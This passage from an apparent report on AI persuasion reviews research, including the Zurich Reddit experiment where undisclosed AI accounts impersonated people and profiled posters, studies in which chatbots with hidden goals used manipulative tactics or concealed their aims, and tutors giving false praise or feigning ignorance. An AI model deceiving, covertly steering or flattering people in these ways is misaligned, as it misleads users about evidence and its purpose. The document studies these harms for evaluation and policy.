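People who post on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to change their minds, so few people consent to persuasion more clearly. One reader of Retraction Watch's article argued that it therefore shouldn't matter who wrote a comment, since any effect comes from the words. This is true of arguments, because the case for paying all teachers more is equally strong whether a teacher or a program makes it, and the poster can examine it either way.

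Testimony is different because readers often can't check it. When someone writes that a foreign hospital neglected them, readers have to trust that this happened to a real patient. If the patient doesn't exist, readers who change their minds have been misled about the evidence. Users of an anonymous forum know that people sometimes lie there, but unlike Diplomacy, the forum doesn't treat lying as part of the game. Its rules also banned undisclosed bots, much as the rules of poker sites do.

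A person who agrees to a debate has not necessarily agreed to be profiled. Anyone on Reddit could look through a poster's history, and a human opponent occasionally might. But a person may discuss an illness in one community, a home town in another and religion in a third, each time for different readers. Combining these posts to infer age, ethnicity and politics produces a description that the poster never gave to anyone. The Zurich accounts could do this for every poster with almost no effort. A poster who tried to do the same to them would have found only an invented person's history.

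How an agent uses a profile also matters. If it infers that a poster is a nurse and chooses an example from a hospital ward, it may be giving the poster the evidence they can best judge. If it pretends to be a nurse so that the poster will trust it, it is using the profile to deceive. A forum could ask posters separately whether AI may reply to them and whether it may read their history before replying. Someone might reasonably agree to replies but not to having their history read.

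### What changed afterwards

The university announced that its ethics committee would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. The committee still relies heavily on researchers' own judgement. Under the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the person responsible for a study fills in a checklist before collecting data, then decides whether the study needs the committee's review. This may work for careful researchers, but the Zurich team had ignored the right advice.

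The coalition urged ethics boards and journals to be especially vigilant about research with generative AI, and called for more openness about experiments on the public, including those run by companies. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future research guidelines include consultation with communities and an explicit ban on impersonating people in places meant for debate.

Reddit banned the accounts and improved its detection tools. No user had ever said they suspected the comments were AI-generated, which the researchers took as a warning. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, and the moderators' announcement fits this, since it lists only 13 accounts as still active. Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Reddit was using AI to look for fake accounts. But according to Novaknown's *Reddit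 Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot, so an account that avoids suspicion can still argue there under an invented identity.

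## Experiments on AI persuasion and what knowing the person adds

In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, AI-written comments were about as persuasive without a profile of the reader as with one, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Other researchers' studies, on people who had agreed to take part, suggest that a chatbot can change minds without knowing much about the person in advance. Many people still expect personalisation (adapting a message to what the sender knows or infers about the recipient) to be the most dangerous part of AI persuasion.

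### GPT-4 with and without personal details

The result most often cited in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to choose convincing arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

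The researchers compared the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent, meaning the probability that this happened divided by the probability that it didn't. The baseline was a human opponent who had no personal details about the person.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
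| GPT-4 with details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81 per cent increase in the odds means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with details was more persuasive than a human about 64 per cent of the time. It was the only opponent that clearly beat the baseline. The table compares each opponent with a human, so the effect of the details on GPT-4 is found by comparing the last two rows. The paper originally concluded that the details helped, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this comparison. The corrected estimate is that the details raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 per cent, with an interval from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher (P = 0.07, originally reported as 0.04). The best estimate still favours personalisation, but the experiment can't establish that it helped.

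The debates were also artificial. Human opponents often had to defend views they didn't hold, and had only a few minutes to use a stranger's personal details. On the topics where opinions were strongest, even GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent had no statistically significant advantage over people.

### A test with 77,000 people

In a much larger experiment, personalisation added less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. Agreement was on average 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

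They tried three ways of personalising the conversations. In one, the model received the person's starting score and written explanation of it. In another, the researchers trained models on earlier conversations along with the participants' attitudes and nine demographic and political details. In the third, a separate "reward model" used the same kind of information to predict which of several draft replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. None of these methods added more than 1 point, and other changes mattered more:

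| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

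Two of the tactics that depend most on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case.

The 0.43 points measure only what information supplied in advance adds to what a model learns about the person during the conversation. In every version of the experiment, people could type their objections and the model could answer them. Someone who wrote that a new railway would cost too much could get a reply about costs, with or without a profile. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Some of that advantage may come from answering the person's own points, though a conversation also leaves room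 for more claims.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation seems to matter a great deal, explaining 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the experiment's conditions. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since instructing one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

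This complicates the idea that persuading with facts is the respectable alternative to manipulation, because nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation in this study. A system that picks the reply it expects to be most persuasive, whether or not the reply is true, comes close to what Klenk calls indifferent influence.

Between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may not willingly spend as long discussing politics with a chatbot in ordinary life.

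### Why an earlier study found more

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about personalisation. In seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, they used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write messages for people with particular personality traits or moral values. One iPhone advertisement was written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted a participant was, the more they preferred the first. The researchers found a similar pattern for openness to experience, but not for agreeableness. Three of the five climate messages written for particular moral values also appealed more to people who held those values.

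These findings conflict less with the later ones than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was or how much they would pay for a product. In one study, participants whose extraversion was one standard deviation higher would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. In a stricter version, each of 320 people saw only one advertisement for the phone. People still found a matching advertisement more persuasive, but it did not reliably raise the price they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise describes experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

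The studies also differed in the kind of information they used about the reader. Teeny and Matz argued that an earlier test by Hackenburg and Margetts, which had found no benefit from personalising political messages, used simple demographics when psychological traits would have worked better. They also argued that the model had barely changed its messages to suit the reader. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the messages had barely changed. They defended their use of demographics because political campaigns can obtain someone's age, race and party but rarely know their personality, and added that they had measured changes in attitude. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) lists matching a person's personality, communication style and demographics as separate forms of personalisation, so a result for one need not apply to the others.

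Several of Matz and colleagues' studies also compared advertisements written for opposite personalities, and it is easier for a matching message to beat a mismatched one than to beat a good general message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals that included generic messages. Messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than the generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat them in only one of the two studies. Part of the apparent benefit of a good match may therefore reflect the harm done by a bad one, and a persuader with a poor model of someone may be more persuasive without using it.

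These results suggest that knowing a few facts about a person usually adds little to a good general argument on a political issue. Personalisation may help more in advertising, where feeling that a product suits you may be enough to get you to look at it. None of these studies tested a chatbot with access to months of someone's private conversations.

### Nine studies of manipulation

The experiments so far measured persuasion of any kind. Google DeepMind set out to study manipulation in particular, which its researchers define much as the opening section does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each study covered one country and one of three subjects:

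- In public policy, participants considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one.
- In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the "explicit steering" condition, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent information or deceive. The control group read a few cards that also favoured one side.

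People counted as having flipped if they started on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. The percentages below come from the study's counts. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, meaning the odds of flipping after talking to the AI divided by the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Subject | Cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate |
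|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

In finance and public policy, both versions of the AI clearly beat the cards, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people flipped. The instruction did matter in health, where only the model told to manipulate beat the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, which may reflect its built-in caution about medical subjects.

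The researchers also checked whether people would act on their new views. In finance, 62 per cent of those who met the AI told to manipulate staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60 per cent for the AI with only a hidden goal and 52 per cent for the cards. On public policy, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but did not reliably increase donations. In the health studies, neither version significantly changed what people did. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a safety test in one country may not predict what a model does elsewhere.

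### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

To see how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search its public policy replies for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions
- making people doubt their own perceptions
- false promises
- pressure to conform
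- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often.

One reason may be that different cues have opposite effects, which a total count hides. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, and those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources tended to produce more. Another reason is that both versions already made a fluent, one-sided case that responded to what the person said, which seems to produce most of the effect in other experiments.

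The correlations don't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. The cue counts are uncertain too, because the language model that counted the cues was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones.

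So developers cannot conclude from a low count of manipulative tactics that a model has little influence on people. A high count may still matter, because trying to frighten someone into a decision is objectionable even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat the use of such tactics and the resulting change in belief as separate harms.

No group in this experiment talked to an AI that argued openly for one side, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the AI and the cards came from the hidden goal and how much from having a conversation. An earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), came closer because its control group also talked to an AI. It randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, which discussed financial choices such as purchases and emotional ones such as how to resolve a conflict.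 A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A manipulative agent covertly pushed an option that served a hidden goal, and a third agent did the same but could also choose from a set of established psychological tactics.

In financial decisions, the odds that people rated the hidden option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the plain manipulative agent as with the neutral agent. In emotional decisions, they were 5.52 times as high. For the agent with psychological tactics, the figures were 7.96 and 5.71, but Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall. The choices were hypothetical and low-stakes. The neutral agent did not promote the hidden option, and an agent that openly promoted it might also have persuaded many people. Still, both experiments suggest that a developer can cause much of the harm by giving an agent a hidden goal, without teaching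 it psychological tactics.

### When fitting the argument to the person helps

An AI can also use what it learns about someone's beliefs to correct a mistake. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model true and none false. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, notes that such effects can extend to beliefs people say are important to them.

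The user model in this case was mostly the person's own reasons. The study doesn't show how much tailoring added, because the comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that telling an AI someone's reasons in advance may add little if the person can state them in the conversation. But a chatbot that could not respond to those reasons would have to guess which part of a theory had convinced someone.

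Suppose Dev won't get a flu jab because his sister caught flu a week after hers. A chatbot that infers this could explain that the injected vaccine contains no live virus and takes about two weeks to protect people, so she may have caught flu before it worked. Another chatbot might infer that Dev feels guilty about rarely visiting his elderly father, and tell him that if his father catches flu and dies, Dev will be to blame. Both chatbots exploit a model of Dev, in the neutral sense, to get him vaccinated. The first gives him a reason he can check, which corrects his mistake. The second uses a painful feeling to make him stop weighing the question, a tactic that would work just as well if the vaccine were useless.

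### Telling people what the chatbot is for

If hidden goals are a large part of the problem, revealing them is an obvious remedy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies. It was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. Everyone used the same chatbot, but one group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions specified which position to argue for and how to persuade people, and required the chatbot to conceal its goal.

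Without a disclosure, attitudes shifted by 12.6 points out of 100. They shifted by 13.1 points with the AI label, which is practically the same, and by 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98 per cent of participants in each group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite similar earlier findings that labelling written messages did not make them less persuasive, and that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

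People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they had not simply lost interest. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

We can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose may put people off more than learning that it has a purpose. The effect might also fade once people have seen many such notices. People who become suspicious may discount true claims along with false ones, so a smaller shift in attitude isn't necessarily a better judgement. An honest vaccination campaign might also lose some influence by disclosing its aims, though it would have no order to conceal them.

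Disclosure had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from an online catalogue in which a random fifth of the books counted as "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, barely above the 20 per cent expected by chance. The share was similar, at 26.8 per cent, with a chatbot that listed those books first but didn't promote them. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent chose one.

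Warning people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling each of those books "Sponsored", only reduced this to 55.5 per cent. The drop was not statistically significant, though a true reduction of around 12 points would also fit the data. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions. It persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent), but hardly anyone could identify the books it had promoted.

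The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. The shoppers learned that some books were sponsored, but they did not see the instructions behind the sales pitch. They may also have reasoned that a sponsored novel could still be good. Little was at stake, as more than 60 per cent of people in every group took a dollar when the researchers offered it instead of the chosen book. Someone choosing a mortgage would have more reason to ask who was paying for the advice.

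Telling people that a message is personalised also seems to make little difference. In one study with 471 participants, Matz and colleagues told some of them that an AI had written the advertisements to appeal to different personalities. Those participants still tended to prefer the advertisement that matched their own personality. But they were rating advertisements, which people already expect to be designed to sell something.

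### What a ban on personalisation would miss

If the averages from the largest experiment apply, a law prohibiting chatbots from using personal data to persuade people would reduce their effect by only about half a point, from nine or ten points. It would not affect a chatbot that makes 25 claims in a few minutes, many of them false, or one that secretly promotes a risky fund. It would also do little to weaken the shopping chatbot's influence, since its sponsored books were chosen at random.

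The law would also be hard to write. A chatbot learns about people from what they type, so a strict ban would stop it from responding to Dev's worry about his sister. If the law exempted what people reveal in the conversation, a chatbot could ask whether they were lonely or in debt and use the answers.

There are still good reasons to restrict some uses of personal data. The experiments mostly gave models a few survey answers and measured average effects on ordinary adults. Akbulut and colleagues list highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people as a subject for future work. An agent that knows when someone drinks, or that they have just lost a job, might have far more influence over that person than the average effects measured in these experiments. Profiling can also wrong people even when it doesn't make a message more persuasive, as with the Reddit posters who were profiled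 without their consent.

A more useful limit would restrict what an agent does with its model of a person. It could let the chatbot answer Dev's mistaken reason but not play on his guilt, and require whoever runs the chatbot to disclose what it is trying to get him to do. The disclosure requirement would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare a notice with the chatbot's instructions. Judging individual replies is harder, as the poor agreement over borderline cases in Google DeepMind's study shows.

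## Tutors that model a pupil's errors

A pupil who opens a tutoring program usually wants it to find out what she doesn't understand and use that to teach her. So she wants the tutor to exploit its model of her, in the neutral sense. The tutor is supposed to do this for her benefit, whereas bargaining agents and political chatbots often use their model of a person on someone else's behalf. But the pupil is often a child, and a school usually chooses the program and pays for it.

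### Keeping track of what a pupil knows

The best-known way to model a pupil is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and after each answer it updates the probability that she does. It needs four numbers for each skill:

- the starting chance that the pupil knows it
- the guess rate, or the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it answers correctly anyway
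- the slip rate, or the chance that a pupil who knows it makes a mistake
- the learning rate, or the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it learns it from one problem

Suppose Leila is learning to add fractions. The tutor starts with a 0.40 chance that she knows how, a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.10. She gets the first problem right. The chance that she knows the skill and didn't slip is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the chance that she doesn't know it and guessed is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The updated estimate is the first as a share of both:

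0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

She may also have learned something from the problem. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. Later answers move it in the same way:

| Leila's answers so far | Estimated chance that she knows the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.79 |
| Right, right | 0.95 |
| Right, wrong | 0.42 |
| Wrong | 0.22 |

The tutor also needs a rule for choosing the next problem. A common rule is to keep the pupil practising a skill until the estimate reaches 0.95, then move on to one that builds on it. Two right answers in a row would take Leila to the next skill, but a right answer followed by a wrong one would leave the estimate almost where it began, so the tutor would give her more fractions to add.

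The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate the four numbers are. On a true-or-false question, a pupil who guesses is right half the time, so the same right answer would raise the estimate only to 0.55 before the allowance for learning. A tutor that ignored the higher chance of a lucky guess would move pupils on too soon.

### Working out why an answer is wrong

Knowledge tracing can show that Leila probably can't add fractions, but not what she is doing wrong. If she writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, she has added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A tutor built on a language model can recognise this and ask her to try 1/2 + 1/2. Her method gives 2/4, which equals 1/2, so she can see for herself that something is wrong.

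Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, works this way when pupils let it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases a conversation with a pupil who had given 48 as the area of a triangle. Khanmigo asked how the pupil got 48, and the pupil said it was 6 times 8. Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle.

Knowledge tracing also works badly when hardly anyone succeeds at the first attempt. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is normal in programming, where a small syntax error can stop a sound solution from running. Under knowledge tracing, these pupils would appear never to learn. For a Python course, the researchers built a system that estimates each pupil's starting level, the level they could reach with practice,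 and how fast they learn. They use a language model to assess how many serious attempts a pupil needed, and whether the pupil asked the tutor for explanations or just for the answer. The system simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the one with the best predicted result, and gives the pupil its first problem.

### What three trials found

In three randomised trials published in 2026, AI tutors had a moderate benefit, a small benefit and an apparent harm.

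The moderate benefit came from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone, which Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) report in *Teaching with Gemini*. Half of the 48 classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and the others had ordinary lessons. Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress and notes that pupils who were already strong in maths benefited most.

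Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly assigning some year groups to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other year groups continued with their usual remedial work. Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises the estimate of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. Both estimates resemble the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

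The apparent harm came from a study at the University of Maryland, which wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, were randomly assigned to teach with or without the assistant. Compared with other classes in the same course, classes with access to the assistant had final grades that were 0.37 SD lower and participation in online course activities that was 0.90 SD lower.

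The assistant probably did not cause all of this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used it. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 SD. If the assistant had harmed only its users, they would have had to lose nearly 2 SD on average, which is hard to believe of a tool that many of them opened once. The result may reflect chance, or instructors may have changed how they taught. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools instructors designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 SD on assessments meant to prevent AI use.

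### What the trials leave open about the pupil model

None of the three trials switched the pupil model on for some pupils and off for others, so they can't show how much it contributed. In Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs on one device and took turns typing, so Gemini was often responding to two children as if they were one. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers also couldn't link conversations to individual test scores. Teachers designed the lessons and led class discussions, which may account for part of the gain.

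In Tennessee, Khan Academy used each pupil's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level. This simple pupil model worked even for pupils who ignored Khanmigo. But in most of the schools, the comparison year groups also used practice software, some of it adaptive. The Maryland assistant drew on course materials chosen by instructors. In a conference version of their paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu and colleagues report that 74 per cent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work, without which a tutor can learn little about the student's errors.

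*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors preparing students for the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate study, and found equivalent gains. Both kinds of tutor received the student's mistakes from a practice test, so the comparison doesn't show how much knowing those mistakes helped.

Chung and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the pupil model. In ten Taipei high schools, everyone on their Python course had the same chatbot, but half got problems chosen by the system and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with personalised problems did 0.15 SD better on a written exam taken without AI. The benefit was about 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for pupils who already knew some Python.

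Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report, a news site on education, says the personalised group spent about an hour on each module, twice as long as the others. The researchers attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra time and effort, though they could not assign those at random. The model may have helped mainly by selecting problems that were hard enough to be worth working on but not so hard that pupils gave up. The trial also doesn't show whether a system that reads chats teaches better than one that only counts right answers, because the comparison group had no adaptive system. A further trial could give some pupils problems chosen from another pupil's record, much as researchers hid past hands from a poker program to test whether it was adapting.

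### Withholding answers and pretending not to know

A tutor sometimes helps most by withholding what the pupil asks for. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided this harm. But unrestricted help doesn't always replace effort. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which some university students had free access to a tutor and others had to read on their own first. Tutoring improved learning without displacing reading.

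A tutor that withholds an answer deceives nobody if it says that it is doing so and why, but it can withhold the answer for too long. One Tennessee pupil, asked for yet another observation about a rectangle, told Khanmigo to give the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong. Refusing at that point may teach the pupil only to stop asking. The Taipei chatbot had a better rule of avoiding giving answers until a pupil had made a substantial effort.

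Feigned ignorance is closer to deception. Explaining something can reveal gaps in one's understanding, so a tutor might claim to have forgotten how to add fractions and ask Leila to remind it. If she believes this, the tutor has given her a false belief for her own benefit. It could help her almost as much honestly by saying, "Pretend I'm in the year below and teach me this." Children understand make-believe, and some educational software already gives them a character to teach.

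### How people judge a lie told for their benefit

Few studies have asked people whether they would accept a helpful lie from a machine. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 online participants to imagine two teammates searching a building for earthquake victims. In one scenario, a teammate falsely says that an area is clear so that the other will search elsewhere. In another, a teammate explains a roundabout route by falsely saying that a single door is blocked, which is quicker than listing all the rubble in the way. Some participants judged a person misleading another person, some judged a robot misleading a person, and some imagined misleading a robot themselves.

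Participants were divided over such lies, and few took a middle position. It made little difference whether a human or a robot misled the person, but participants were more willing to mislead a robot than a person. Support for the lie about the door fell when they learned that a human teammate would find out. They were much more comfortable with an explanation that was true but simplified, even if it didn't describe how the speaker had chosen the route. Only 15 per cent opposed one person giving another such an explanation.

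The respondents were adults imagining an emergency in which a lie might save lives, so their answers are weak evidence about schools. If anything, a tutor has less excuse to lie, because it usually has time to explain. The opinions of respondents who expected the lie to come out are also more relevant here, since a pupil who is falsely told that she has mastered fractions will find out in the exam.

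Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such lies with those that doctors once told patients for their own good. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and each deception that is discovered weakens other patients' trust. They add that the doctor-patient relationship is unequal but aims to restore the patient's independence, an aim they think most relationships with machines lack. Tutoring shares this aim, because a pupil who learns something no longer needs help with it. That aim may justify a tutor in deciding what to reveal first, but a pupil who can't trust what the tutor tells her about her work is less able to manage without the tutor.

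### Praise, familiar faces and time on the app

Inflated praise is probably the most common of these lies. When one Tennessee pupil clicked a button for help checking an answer, Khanmigo replied, "Great job asking for help." That is harmless encouragement, though pupils may learn to ignore it. It is worse to tell Leila that she is great at fractions when the tutor's own estimate is 0.22. The tutor could be kind and still truthful by saying that she chose the right first step, or that most people find this topic hard. Inspectors can catch false praise by comparing what the tutor told her with what its pupil model estimated.

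A tutor may also mislead pupils about who is helping them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM Team and the company Eedi (2025), reports a trial of AI tutoring with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat in which an AI drafted the messages and an expert checked them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented this tutor as human. That was partly true, because a person was responsible for every message. But pupils may try harder or admit more when they think a person is writing to them, and the researchers could have told them that a teacher and an AI were working together.

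Goblins, a maths program in Arizona, uses a familiar face more openly, by having pupils talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher. Jing Liu, who studied the program, told Barshay that this made pupils want to practise. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The cartoon relies on a child's trust in the teacher, which seems acceptable as long as the teacher sets the work and can see what the cartoon says.

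Points, badges and streaks, which reward pupils for practising every day, are harder to judge. The Taipei result suggests that a tutor can help by getting pupils to spend extra time, so a prompt that brings a tired pupil back for ten more minutes may do her good. Exam results and the tutor's own running estimates can show whether the time was worthwhile, whereas a companion chatbot that seeks more of a user's time has no exam to check against. If Leila has reached 0.95 on a skill and the app urges her to repeat it to keep a 60-day streak, the prompt serves the company's usage figures. The developer could end the streak when she has learned the skill, or count days off as part of it.

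### Who can agree on a child's behalf

All of these methods are paternalistic to some degree, because they override or steer someone's choices for that person's own good. This is easier to justify for a ten-year-old, who can't yet judge what she will lose by skipping the exercises, than for an adult student who wants a quick answer because another deadline matters more. An adult could agree in advance to let a tutor hold back answers, and decide for how long. In Maryland, instructors chose between a mode that explained directly and one that guided students towards an answer. Letting the students choose would have respected their judgement more, though many might have chosen the mode that taught them less.

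Young children can't give informed consent, so adults give it for them. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and assent from pupils. Assent is a child's own agreement, which carries less legal weight than consent but lets the child refuse. Even a young child can understand that the program remembers mistakes in order to choose the next question, and that a teacher can read the chat.

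Schools make many decisions without asking each family, including which textbook to use and which pupils need extra maths. That authority reasonably covers a tutor that tracks errors, since teachers have always tracked them. It is weaker if parents can't find out what the program records, or if refusing means their child misses the lesson. The Tennessee pupils used Khan Academy in sessions they had to attend. That makes sense for remedial teaching, but it means their attendance didn't show consent. A school that wants real permission has to offer an equivalent lesson without the software.

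### Using the pupil model for something else

A school's permission to use a pupil model for teaching does not cover using it to sell things. A record of what a child gets wrong, when she gives up and how she reacts to failure would be valuable to a company that sells exam preparation to worried parents. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, an education company, of using children's data for advertising and of leaving schools to obtain the parental consent the law required. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the regulator suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay. Parents who trusted the school's choice of software had little reason to suspect that the company also ran an advertising business.

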